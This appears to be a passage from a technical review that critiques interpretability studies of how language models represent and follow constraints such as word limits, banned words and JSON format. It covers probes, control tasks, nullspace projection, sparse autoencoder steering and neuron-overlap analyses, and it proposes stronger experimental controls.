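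The link with phrasing has at least two possible explanations. Some wordings may lead the model to represent the constraint more clearly, so that "leave out the word 'meeting'" succeeds where a clumsier version fails. The direction would then reflect something that affects compliance. Alternatively, some wordings may happen to be more common among the successes, and the probe may have learned to recognise them. To test this, researchers could reword failing prompts so that the activation moves along the direction, then count how many of the new answers comply. If the activation moved but the answers didn't improve, that would favour the second explanation.

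If each of Rocchetti and Ferrara's prompts was followed by equal numbers of complying and violating texts, the prompt's wording could not have helped their probes predict compliance before the text began. A wording that made the model more likely to comply would have had no effect on the labels.

### What gives a text away

Once the text begins, the probes in Rocchetti and Ferrara's study can compare it with the request, but some are suspiciously accurate. Probes for exact character count exceed 0.9 accuracy within the first layers. Their average accuracy over all layers, all kinds of probe and all three positions (before the text, within it and at its end) is 0.82 in Llama and 0.84 in the other two models. If the positions have equal weight and accuracy before the text is 0.5, accuracy at the other two positions must average about 0.98 in Llama and almost exactly 1 in the others. Even if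 accuracy at the end of the text were perfect, accuracy within it would have to be about 0.96 in Llama.

A running count could not do this well. The requested lengths are 30, 50, 100, 140, 200 and 280 characters. During the first 30 characters, no text has exceeded any limit, so the count doesn't help. After 120 characters, a text has failed a request for 30, 50 or 100, but it may still meet or miss the other three. Suppose each text follows its own request half the time and otherwise follows one of the other five, each equally often. The best possible guess from the request and the count so far is then correct at about 72% of positions, or 75% if short and long texts have equal weight.

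The probes must therefore have had some other clue to the text's final length or label, unless the team took most activations from near the ends of texts. One possible clue is the text's source. Language models rarely hit an exact character count, so many of the correct texts probably came from the web. If some of the violations were failed attempts by language models, a probe would only have to tell web prose from model prose, which it might do in the first layers from vocabulary and punctuation. This shortcut wouldn't work if the team followed the swapping rule strictly, because every text would serve as both a success and a violation. But then it is hard to see how an early layer could compare the request with a length that the text hasn't reached yet. Forbidden words raise the same problem, since accuracy is nearly as high even though a violation isn't visible until the word appears.

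For JSON, the explanation is simpler. If the violations are malformed, as in the published example, the first character can give them away.

### Controls for probes

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced control tasks using probes that read the activations of ELMo, an early language model, and gave each word one of 45 labels, such as noun or verb. In the control task, they assigned each distinct word one of these labels at random and kept it wherever the word appeared. A probe can only learn this task by recognising individual words.

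| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network beat the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real labels but by more than 21 points on the random ones, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. Rocchetti and Ferrara used nonlinear probes with a 128-unit hidden layer and reported no control task.

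The method also matters for comparing layers. In ELMo, linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. The same effect could explain why some constraints look so readable in the early layers of newer models.

Low selectivity has more than one possible cause. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaced the classifier with a prompt to the language model itself and reached 74.5% on random labels. Control tasks rest on the assumption that only the probe can learn the random labels, but with this method a capable language model could learn them too.

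Assigning each word a random label wouldn't detect the specific shortcuts in the studies of constraints. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control that is easier to adapt. Its probes predict which activations from a chain of reasoning will lead to a correct answer when researchers insert them into another run. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting their position. The control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other relation between activations and labels. The real probes beat this control in all 50 comparisons, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

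Heo and colleagues' data would need the equivalent shuffle within each constraint type, to catch a probe that had only learned which types are easy. For stored texts, one control is to have the model read them without the request. If a probe can still separate the "complied" texts from the "violated" ones, it isn't detecting compliance, because there is no request to comply with.

It also helps to compare a probe with predictions made from the text alone. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried to predict whether a model's answer would be correct from the first 48 tokens of its reasoning, before it had stated any answer. A probe on the activations had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a classifier that used only the words of the prompt and those 48 tokens, and 0.515 for simple surface features. The probe's advantage was therefore 0.243 over the surface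 features but only 0.117 over the word classifier. A fine-tuned language model given the same text was a stronger baseline, and predictions from the activations were not clearly better than its predictions across questions.

### The comparison with open-ended text

Rocchetti and Ferrara also tested whether the directions their probes use respond only to constraints. They took activations from open-ended text, such as a continuation of "What a beautiful", and measured the intensity, which is how much of each activation lies along the directions for a given constraint type. In the earlier example, with activation (3, 4) and direction (1, 0), the intensity is 3.

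In Llama, open-ended text had intensities near zero for almost every constraint type except topic and toxicity, while prompts with constraints had higher intensities. In Qwen, open-ended text often had a higher intensity than constrained text, including for character count, term inclusion and JSON. Gemma was in between. The team infers that the signal is fairly specific to constraints in Llama, while Qwen's probes rely largely on general features of language.

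The contrast between models may be real, but this baseline can't establish what causes it. The prompts with constraints used the chat template, which marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, but the open-ended text did not. A direction that responded only to the template would produce the pattern seen in Llama. To test for constraints, the baseline should keep the template and drop only the constraint, as in "Generate a sentence."

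Intensity also ignores sign. If compliance puts an activation at +3 along a direction and violation puts it at −3, both have an intensity of 3, so the two groups overlap completely even though a probe could separate them perfectly. Overlap in intensity between successes and failures is therefore weak evidence that a direction carries no information about compliance. Intensity also rises when activations are larger overall, which may have nothing to do with constraints.

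### Recognising compliance and producing it

Once a text has begun, Rocchetti and Ferrara's experiment resembles asking someone which of other people's emails follow the instructions. A person can judge this well and still fail to follow the instructions in their own emails. At best, the probes show that a model represents a mismatch between a request and a text as it reads. Activations from stored texts can't show whether the model uses that information to choose its next word.

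The probes may detect violations by how surprising the text is, rather than by a mismatch with the constraint itself. A 20-word sentence is an unlikely continuation after a request for five words, and the model's activations probably reflect how unexpected each word is. But surprise is a general signal, so we would expect a probe that relied on it to transfer widely between constraint types, and most of the paper's probes did not.

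The peak at the closing token doesn't require a final check either. Whether a text meets a word or character count isn't settled until it ends, so more information is available to a probe there than at any earlier point.

Heo and colleagues' design is closer to production because the labels describe what the model did. It leaves open whether the activation contains a plan, a sign of how clearly the model has represented the request, or just a feature of prompts that the model tends to handle well. Of the two designs, only this one could have found a universal signal before the answer, but the signal it found did not carry over to new constraint types.

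Sampling several answers to the same prompt would separate forecasting from monitoring. Suppose a model writes ten emails from one prompt with a 50-word limit, and four are too long. Before the first word, all ten have the same activation, so a probe can at most predict the prompt's success rate. If a probe at the 20th word can tell which emails will end up too long, the activations must contain information about the individual email. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* found such a signal for correctness when comparing two answers to the same question. To find out whether word and character limits share a signal while the model is writing, researchers could train the probe on emails with word limits and test it on pairs of answers to a single prompt with a character limit.

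## Removing one constraint's information and testing another

Besides measuring probe transfer, Rocchetti and Ferrara used nullspace projection to test whether the probe for one constraint type depends on information about another. They removed the information about one type (the source) from the activations, then checked whether the probe for a second type (the target) still worked.

### Iterative nullspace projection

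Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) developed the method in *Null It Out* to keep information such as gender out of a classifier's decisions. Each round trains a linear probe on what the previous rounds left and subtracts the probe's direction, which gives a series of directions w₁, w₂ and so on. Rocchetti and Ferrara stopped when a new probe's test accuracy fell below 0.55.

The rowspace is the set of all linear combinations of these directions, and the nullspace is the set of all vectors perpendicular to all of them. Each activation is the sum of a rowspace part and a nullspace part, and the projection keeps only the nullspace part. For example, if w₁ and w₂ point along the first two axes, the activation (3, 4, 5) has the rowspace part (3, 4, 0) and the nullspace part (0, 0, 5).

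The repetition is needed because the best probe direction usually differs from the line that joins the two classes' average activations. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) gives the standard formula for the direction that best separates two classes, which puts less weight on directions in which activations vary a lot within each class. Suppose the class averages differ by (1, 1), but the second coordinate has four times the variance of the first. The best probe direction is then proportional to (1, 0.25). Removing the activations' component along that direction leaves a difference of about (−0.18, 0.71) between the averages, which a second probe can still detect.

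Even after many rounds, the projection removes only information that linear probes can detect. When Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased words from female-biased ones fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85%.

Rocchetti and Ferrara measure the damage to the target probe as a normalised drop:

(base − ablated) / (base − 0.5),

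where "base" is the probe's accuracy on intact activations and "ablated" is its accuracy after the projection. A fall from 0.90 to 0.70 gives 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.5, so the probe has lost half its advantage over guessing. A value of 0 means no damage and 1 means that the probe does no better than chance. Dividing by the advantage over guessing makes weak probes look more dependent. A loss of 0.05 gives a drop of 0.13 for a probe that starts at 0.90, but 0.33 for one that starts at 0.65.

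### A few large drops, mostly in one direction

Rocchetti and Ferrara computed this drop for each pair of constraint types, in both directions. Few pairs had large drops, and the drops were asymmetric. Llama's topic probe lost accuracy when they removed the information for sentiment or term exclusion. Gemma's topic and word-count probes and Qwen's register probe each depended on several other types. Removing the general probe's information had little effect on most specialists. Rocchetti and Ferrara suggest that types with high interdependence "may require compositional skills rather than atomic capabilities".

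The result for the general probe is the most useful for testing the universal mechanism. If all the specialists used the same signal, removing it would reduce them all to chance. If the nine types instead had nine perpendicular directions, as in the toy model for the general probe's accuracy, the general probe would use their sum. Removing that direction would lower a specialist's accuracy only from 0.76 to about 0.75, a normalised drop of 0.05. The next general probe would then be close to chance, so the procedure would stop there.

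Shared skills would also produce a small drop. If the nine types formed three groups of three, with one direction for each group, removing the general direction would lower a specialist's accuracy from 0.76 to about 0.72, a normalised drop of 0.16. A small drop therefore counts against the universal mechanism but hardly distinguishes atomic representations from shared skills. It counts against the universal mechanism only if the specialists detect compliance itself. If the model has a universal signal but some specialists rely on shortcuts such as malformed JSON, those specialists would stay accurate after the signal is removed.

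Llama's topic probe depends on the same two types to which it transferred well. To score about 0.8 on sentiment data, the topic probe's direction must overlap with directions that carry information about sentiment. The projection removes those directions, so we'd expect it to damage the topic probe unless the overlapping part matters little for topic. The overlap may be real, but both tests mostly measure that same overlap, so the second adds little independent confirmation.

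### Does asymmetry indicate composition?

Composition can produce symmetric drops in probe scores rather than a one-way dependence, even though a composite skill needs its parts and the parts don't need the composite. Suppose the topic direction is an equal mixture of perpendicular directions for sentiment and term exclusion, which puts it at 45 degrees to each. If noise is equal in every direction and all three probes start at 0.90, removing the sentiment direction lowers the topic probe to about 0.82, a normalised drop of 0.21. Removing the topic direction lowers the sentiment probe by the same amount.

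Asymmetry can arise without any composition if the procedure removes different numbers of directions. Suppose it removes five for type B and one for type A. B's original probe uses almost only the first number in the activation. The second to fifth numbers contain weak traces of B, and later probes score 0.56 or 0.57 on them, which is above the cut-off of 0.55, so the procedure removes those numbers too. A's probe uses only the fifth number.

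| Information removed | Numbers set to zero | Effect on the other type's probe | Normalised drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type B | first to fifth | A falls from 0.90 to 0.50 | 1 |
| Type A | fifth | B stays at about 0.90 | about 0 |

A uses none of the skill behind B's original probe, even though A looks completely dependent on B and B looks independent of A. The two types share only a feature that happened to correlate weakly with compliance in B's examples.

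Rocchetti and Ferrara don't report how many directions they removed for each type, so it's unclear how much of their asymmetry comes from this. A type with a weak signal will often reach the 0.55 cut-off after few rounds. Few directions would then be removed for that type, but it would be tested after larger removals for other types. Its low starting accuracy would also inflate its normalised drop. Topic has the lowest average probe accuracy in all three models and is one of the most dependent types in two of them. Weak signal can't be the full explanation, since sentiment is nearly as weak in Gemma but isn't unusually dependent, and Qwen's most dependent type is register. The accuracy averages also cover all layers and probes, whereas the removal test used only the best linear probes.

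To test for composition more directly, researchers could remove the same number of directions for every constraint type, and also remove the two supposed parts of a type together. If topic is built from sentiment and term exclusion, removing either should somewhat reduce the topic probe's performance, and removing both should reduce it much more than removing one of them along with an unrelated type.

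### Correlated features, fixed probes and different layers

The removed directions may also contain information about something other than the source constraint. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that this can happen even under favourable conditions. In its setting, separate parts of the activation represent two concepts, and the features of the first are enough to classify every example correctly. A probe that maximises the gap between its two classes will still use features of the second concept if they help with the examples closest to the boundary.

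Their example is a classifier that predicts a person's profession and ignores gender. Suppose the first number in the activation represents profession and the second represents gender. A probe that detected only gender would have the direction (0, 1), but if the two concepts correlate in the training data, the probe's direction may be (0.6, 0.8) instead. Projecting out that direction moves two people with the same profession from (1, 2) and (1, −2) to (−0.32, 0.24) and (1.6, −1.2). The profession number is now negative for the first person and positive for the second, so the classifier predicts different professions for them. Its accuracy falls, and someone using the removal test would wrongly conclude that it had relied on gender. In experiments on four datasets, Kumar and colleagues found that stronger correlation between the concepts led nullspace projection to remove more of the features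 needed for the main task, until the classifier's accuracy fell to chance.

Rocchetti and Ferrara swap answers between requests, which protects against part of this problem because the same text then appears under both labels. But the violations for term exclusion probably came from somewhere else. If they came from a different kind of text, the directions for term exclusion could contain information about subject or source. Removing those directions might then damage the topic probe for reasons unrelated to any skill for leaving words out.

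Another problem is that the target probe was never trained on altered activations. Suppose activations average (1, 1) for violations and (2, 2) for successes, and the probe predicts "complied" when the two numbers sum to more than 3. Removing the second number leaves sums of about 1 and 2, so the probe now predicts "violated" every time. Its accuracy on balanced data is then 0.5 and the normalised drop is 1, although the first number still separates the classes. Retraining the probe, or just refitting its cut-off, would show that the information was still there.

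Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) discuss a more general version of this problem in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* They removed information about the grammatical number of a sentence's subject from the activations of BERT, an early language model, and point out that the subject of any real sentence is either singular or plural. The altered activations therefore correspond to no possible text, so a probe's output on them is hard to interpret. Removing information about whether a text meets or exceeds its word limit creates the same problem, because every text does one or the other.

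They scored each intervention from 0 to 1 on completeness, which measures how thoroughly it changed the targeted property, and selectivity, which measures how little it changed a probe's predictions for another property. In BERT's final layer, nullspace projection reached 0.33 on completeness and 0.78 on selectivity at its best setting. AlterRep uses the same kind of classifiers to push activations from "singular" to "plural" instead of erasing the distinction. It reached 1.00 on completeness and 0.72 on selectivity.

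Selectivity measures nearly the same thing as Rocchetti and Ferrara's matrix, which is how much a probe's results for one property change when researchers remove another. Canby and colleagues treat such a change as a side effect of an imprecise method, whereas Rocchetti and Ferrara treat it as evidence that the two types depend on each other. We can't use the BERT result to estimate how large a drop this side effect alone would cause, because it measures shifts in probability, not accuracy. But it does show that a method can noticeably disturb a property it wasn't meant to change.

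*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applied these measures to Llama 3 8B. Its new intervention, HDMI, reached perfect completeness and usually balanced the two scores better than AlterRep and two other methods. Researchers therefore no longer need nullspace projection to alter a property in a model of this size.

Differences between layers could also hide real dependencies. If directions from one layer don't line up with those in another, removing them wouldn't harm the target probe even if the model used a shared skill. Rocchetti and Ferrara argue that the directions are aligned well enough because related types cluster across distant layers. This argument is partly circular, because how well the clusters reflect related skills is also in question.

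### Random directions and other controls

Researchers also need to remove the same number of random directions, to show that a drop comes from losing the source's information and not just from losing part of the activation. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced this control when it used nullspace projection to test what BERT needs to predict words. If removing random directions does as much damage, the experiment gives no evidence that the model uses the property.

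*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of these tests and tried newer ways of removing information. One of these, mean projection, subtracts the directions between class averages and needs no repeated training. Before any removal, BERT predicted words with 94.1% accuracy.

| Property removed | Method | Projections | Accuracy after removal | Accuracy after the same number of random projections |
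|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic dependency | Nullspace projection | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Syntactic dependency | Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Fine part of speech | Nullspace projection | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Fine part of speech | Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Coarse part of speech | Nullspace projection | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% |
| Coarse part of speech | Mean projection | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% |

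In the first and third rows, nullspace projection removed so much that random projections did even more damage. With mean projection, random removal had almost no effect, so the loss came from the chosen directions. LEACE, which is mathematically guaranteed to remove all linear information about a property, also passed this control.

The number of directions that nullspace projection removes can vary between attempts. For fine part of speech, Elazar and colleagues removed 585 directions, and random removal left accuracy at 56.5%. A repeat of the study needed 765 projections, and random removal left accuracy at only 4.9%, so the repeat failed a control that the original study had passed.

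Rocchetti and Ferrara report no control that removes random directions. They may have needed one less, because compliance has only two labels, so each round removes one direction instead of dozens. Removing 100 random directions would remove about 11% of a probe direction's squared length in Qwen, whose activations have 896 entries, and about 2% in Llama. A more demanding control would use the same number of rounds to remove something irrelevant that is still easy to read from the activations, such as whether the text begins with a vowel. Mean projection removes exactly one direction for a label with two values, so using it would also eliminate asymmetry caused by removing different numbers of directions.

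Elazar and colleagues also checked whether removing a property damaged other information. After the removal, they gave the property's correct value back to the model as extra input and retrained the final step. Performance recovers if losing that property caused the drop. In the repeat, accuracy after removing syntactic dependency returned to about 97% with mean projection but only 87% with nullspace projection. An equivalent test for constraints would restore only the source constraint's compliance label and check whether a retrained target probe recovers.

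### Probe accuracy and behaviour

Rocchetti and Ferrara call their removal test causal, but they never ran the models on the altered activations. They stored the activations, projected them and gave them to another probe. A drop in that probe's performance therefore shows that the two probes depend on overlapping information, but not that removing this information would change the model's answer.

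Elazar and colleagues fed the altered activations into BERT's word-prediction step, and the results often differed from what we would expect from the probes' accuracy. Linear probes detected where phrases begin and end with 85% and 83% accuracy, compared with about 59% for always guessing the more common label. Yet removing this information improved word prediction by 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points. Across six properties, the rank correlation between a probe's accuracy and the property's importance for word prediction was close to zero. Six properties are too few to establish that there is no relation, but BERT clearly contains information about phrase boundaries that it doesn't use in the word-prediction step. It may have used that information in an earlier layer.

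Removing the directions a probe uses may also leave in place the ones that most affect the model's behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions ranging from the best probe to the difference between class averages, while keeping the disturbance to unrelated text constant. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three recent models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference between averages than the best direction for probing was. Two constraint types could therefore have overlapping probe directions while the model acts on them through different ones, or the reverse.

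### Comparing whole subspaces

For the groups of constraint types described in the section on probes, Rocchetti and Ferrara compared rowspaces using projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) introduced this method to compare neural networks. Projecting the pooled activations onto two types' rowspaces gives two versions of the same data. The analysis finds one direction in each version such that the activations' positions along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds a second pair of directions uncorrelated with the first, then a third, and so on.

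The final similarity is an average of these correlations, weighted by how much of the activations each pair accounts for. With correlations of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 and weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the similarity is 0.67, compared with an unweighted average of 0.47. A clustering algorithm then starts with each type in its own group and repeatedly merges the groups that fit together best. It produces a tree even when the types are unrelated.

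Rocchetti and Ferrara interpret a similarity of 0 to mean that two subspaces are perpendicular and 1 to mean that they are identical. But the method measures correlation in the data, so perpendicular directions can have a similarity of 1. For example, if the activations are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (5, 5), the first and second coordinates correlate perfectly even though their axes are perpendicular.

Pooling activations from different layers can create such correlations. Suppose half the activations come from an early layer and average (0, 0), and half come from a late layer and average (4, 4). Even if the two numbers are uncorrelated within each layer and have a variance of 1, their correlation in the pool is 0.8. Small samples also raise the scores. *Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support* (2016) warns that canonical correlations tend to be much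 too high unless there are many more samples than dimensions. Both problems would usually make types look more alike, so they don't undermine the finding that no two types were very similar, but they could change which types are grouped together.

Term exclusion with toxicity is the only pair that appears in all three models. Comparing the models two at a time adds little evidence, since the number of shared pairs is again close to the number expected by chance.

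| Models compared | Pairs grouped together in both | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma and Llama | 4 | 5.3 |
| Gemma and Qwen | 4 | 2.7 |
| Llama and Qwen | 2 | 2.0 |

The three pairings among character count, word count and JSON account for most of the agreement between Gemma and Qwen, and a researcher might have predicted them. The other groups are less convincing. In Qwen, for example, term inclusion is grouped with sentiment, which Rocchetti and Ferrara explain as "positive constraints and affect". But half of the sentiment requests ask for a negative review, and one could find a similar explanation for almost any pair of types.

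For Llama's topic probe, the groups don't match the removal test results, just as they didn't match the transfer scores, even though the removal test uses the same kind of rowspaces. This could happen if the topic probe relies on a direction along which activations vary little, because the weighted similarity would give that direction little influence. In that case, the removal test would be the better guide to what the probe uses, and the clustering would be closer to a description of how the bulk of the activations vary.

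### Changing one concept at a time

Even if a better-controlled experiment found that word limits and formal tone occupy separate subspaces, that would not by itself show that a model handles them independently. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) found a case where this inference fails. They generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained probes on the activations of Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B. Each probe was accurate on its own concept and close to chance on the others, which, like weak probe transfer, seems to indicate atomic representations.

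Mueller and colleagues then increased the single internal feature most closely associated with each concept. These features came from sparse autoencoders, which the next section explains. Changing one feature often changed several concepts. The researchers divided the effect on the intended concept by the total effect on the others, and the average ratio ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model and the method used to find the features. At 0.25, the unintended effects add up to four times the intended one, but they are spread over seven to nine other values, such as "past tense" or "negative", so each is on average about half as large as the intended effect.

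When the team changed two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects (R² of at least 0.98), so these side effects did not come from interactions between features. Mueller and colleagues conclude that separate, non-interacting subspaces are not enough to establish that two mechanisms are independent. Even if a matrix for constraints showed no large drops, then, changing how a model handles word limits might still change its tone. Their evidence is limited because they used small models and measured the effects with probes on the final layer instead of in generated text.

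*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) measures how erasing a concept affects what a model produces. It removes knowledge of 18 concepts, such as Harry Potter, from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, which Rocchetti and Ferrara probed at the same sizes. It then tests the models on the erased concept and on neighbouring ones, such as other fantasy novels. Erasure lowered accuracy much more on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones, where the model only has to recognise the right answer. A compliance probe run on stored texts is closer to the multiple-choice test, so it could keep working after a removal that stops the model from writing compliant text.

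*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) measures how erasing one concept from an image generator affects its ability to draw others, and records the results in a complete matrix. Erasing "English Springer", a breed of dog, harmed closely related concepts and hardly changed most others. Constraints should show the same pattern if they rely on shared intermediate skills. The equivalent experiment would project out the directions for word limits while a language model writes, then count how many answers still meet a character limit and how many still have a formal tone. If only the character-limit count fell, and removing random directions changed neither count, that would be good evidence that word and character limits share a length skill.

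## Neurons and sparse features shared between instructions

Nullspace projection removes whole subspaces, each of which may mix a skill with whatever correlates with it. Researchers have also looked for smaller parts shared between instructions, such as single neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders

Polysemantic neurons make this search difficult. The usual explanation for them is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that tries to recover these directions. Its encoder turns an activation h into a long list of weights a₁, a₂ and so on, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned vectors:

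ĥ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b.

Each pair of a weight and its vector is a feature, and b is a constant. In the standard version, which *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) describes, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + …).

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises large weights, which pushes most of them to zero. Suppose the learned vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) equals three times the first plus four times the second, or five times the third. Both reconstructions are exact, but the weights sum to 7 in the first and 5 in the second, so training favours the second, which uses a single feature. Real dictionaries of features are much larger. One for Llama 3.1 8B has about 32,000 features, roughly eight times the number of entries in an activation.

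### Steering with features for an instruction

He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SAIF*, used sparse autoencoders to find features for translating into French, English or Chinese, for summarising, and for including a keyword. Only the keyword instruction is a constraint; the others are carrier tasks. The team compared 800 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they included the instruction. They scored each feature by the share of pairs in which it was active with the instruction and inactive without it.

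To steer the model, they left the instruction out of the prompt and added the top-scoring features to the activation, each at the average strength it had when the instruction was present. For French translation, the top-scoring feature never worked on its own, and neither did one that responded strongly to text about translation. Accuracy stayed near zero with fewer than five features, improved at about ten, peaked at 15 and fell as the number approached 30.

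At the peak, GPT-4o-mini judged that Gemma 2 2B followed the instruction completely in about a quarter of cases, and at least partly in about 70%. The paper claims more than 30% complete success across tasks, but its own figures for French on this model are 23% to 25%. The looser measure counts answers that mention the instruction without carrying it out. One steered answer, meant to include the word "Sunday", was "To Include Sunday in text, please provide more information." (A checking program would pass it.)

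He and colleagues conclude from the need for 15 features that an instruction consists of several concepts. The evidence doesn't establish this, because 15 features also change the activation more than one does. If their vectors are perpendicular and equally strong, the total change is about 3.9 (√15) times as long as the change from one feature. A fairer comparison would scale one feature's vector up to the length of the total change and also test 15 random features. The autoencoder may also have split one concept into several features, which He and colleagues mention as a reason for needing more.

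The choice of layer is another problem, because steering worked best in the last layer, where partial or complete success was 64%, against 33% one layer earlier. No later layer processes a feature added there, so the feature can only change the scores of the next tokens. The second-ranked feature mainly raises the scores of "French", "France" and "Paris". The steering may therefore work partly by making the model write "French translation" and then continue as it would from any text containing those words. That would explain many of the partial successes, but it wouldn't show which skills the model uses to translate.

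He and colleagues wrote each instruction in six ways, three in English and one each in Chinese, German and Japanese, and looked for features that responded to all six. Because they selected features for recurring across wordings, that recurrence is not a finding. To test for it, they would need to select features using five wordings and count how many also respond to the sixth.

They don't report how many features the lists for different instructions share. Several of the 15 French features respond to passages about sentences, quotations or the meanings of words. Such features would probably also appear on the list for summarising, since one wording of that instruction was "Summarize this sentence." That overlap would come from the wording, so it could occur even if translating and summarising used no common skill.

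### Neurons and experts for types of instruction

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts*, measured overlap. They collected 1,200 instructions of six types: classification, code, general questions, open-ended generation, mathematics and summarisation. These are whole tasks rather than constraints on an answer, so the results are only indirect evidence about constraints such as word limits and tone.

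The team ran each instruction through two Llama 2 chat models, one Mistral model and one Qwen model, and recorded how often each neuron was active across the instruction's tokens. They labeled the most frequently active neurons "instruction-specific" and compared the sets of these neurons using Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. For example, two sets of 100 neurons each that share 40 have a similarity of 40/160, or 0.25.

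Overlap was higher between instructions of the same type than between instructions of different types in all four models, most clearly for classification, summarisation, code and mathematics. The averages within a type seem to include comparisons of each instruction with itself, which explains part of the difference, but at most 0.02 with 50 instructions per type.

A bigger problem is that the "instruction-specific" neurons may not be specific to instructions, because the method selects neurons that are often active while the model reads an instruction without checking whether they are just as active on other text. Suppose two instructions each have a set of 100 neurons, of which 50 are active on almost any text and the other 50 are unique to that instruction. The similarity would be 50/150, or 0.33, even if the instructions shared no skill. Overlap within a type also has a simple explanation,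 because a neuron that responds to digits would appear in the sets for many mathematics problems.

Classification and summarisation overlapped strongly, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to shared skills. But the human-written instructions for both types came from the same source, the FLAN Collection, so they may share a style. One begins "In this task, you are given a text from tweets" and another "Given the background description of some cooking related query". The team could test this by comparing only the AI-generated half of each type.

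The Qwen model is a mixture of experts. In each layer, a router sends every token to four of 60 small networks, called experts. The pattern of experts used was also more similar within types than between them. Expert 52 was among the five most active for all six types, but this count combines different layers, and expert 52 is a different network in each layer.

Many of the selected neurons were the same before and after the models were fine-tuned to follow instructions. In the smaller Llama model, the two sets had a similarity of 0.56 to 0.62, so about three-quarters of the neurons were the same if the sets were equally large. The base model follows instructions much less reliably, so many of these neurons may have more to do with reading the text than with obeying it. Zhang and colleagues did not switch off any of the neurons, so the "critical role" that their abstract attributes to them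 remains untested.

*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests individual neurons and attention heads (the parallel units in an attention step) by copying the weights of one at a time from a fine-tuned model into its base model. It measures how closely an activation aligns with the direction for the instruction, and scores each neuron or head by how much of the gap in alignment between the two models the copied weights close. If the alignment is 0.2 in the base model, 0.7 in the fine-tuned model and 0.3 after copying, the score is 20%.

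These results suggest that early parts of the model supply the signal, attention heads in the middle layers gather and route it, and later parts specific to the instruction turn it into an answer. Bigoulaeva and colleagues similarly found that different instructions used similar attention heads in early layers and different ones in later layers. But most heads were active, which alone produces overlap. If two instructions each activate a random 80% of the heads, the expected Jaccard similarity is about 0.67.

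Early sharing followed by later specialisation doesn't exactly match any of the three hypotheses. Parts that serve all instructions could just be processing the prompt. Neither analysis isolates a group of parts that serves only related instructions, as an intermediate skill would.

### How a ban on a word fails

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, studied a real constraint type in detail. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 2,500 questions that each had one obvious one-word answer, such as the capital of France. It answered them with and without the instruction not to use that word. If P₀ is the word's probability without the ban, the fitted violation rate is

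1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76P₀)).

This gives 5% for a word the model would never have used and 45% for one it was certain to use. The measured rates were 5% for P₀ below 0.2 and 44% for P₀ of 0.8 or more.

In Rana's data, banning a word raised its probability in 27% of failures, although people often suppose that these failures happen because naming a word makes the model more likely to use it. The ban also raised the probability in 13% of successes, making about 16% of all prompts. In another 40% of failures the probability did fall, but not enough, and in the rest it changed little. The increases were largest for words that the model was unlikely to use anyway, averaging 0.41 among the 62 failures with P₀ below 0.2. This follows partly from the definition of failure, since an unlikely word can hardly become the model's first choice unless its probability rises.

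Rana used the logit lens to find where successes and failures diverge. This method applies the model's final step to the activation at an earlier layer to see which words are most probable at that point. The word's probability stayed near zero through layer 21. For words with a P₀ of at least 0.8, it then rose to 0.93 or 0.94 without the ban, while with the ban it ended at 0.22 in successes and 0.86 in failures.

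In the last layer, the MLP added 12.4 to the forbidden word's logit in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. Most of the difference in that layer therefore came from the MLP, although this may only reflect the input it received from earlier layers. Attention to the instruction hardly differed between successes and failures.

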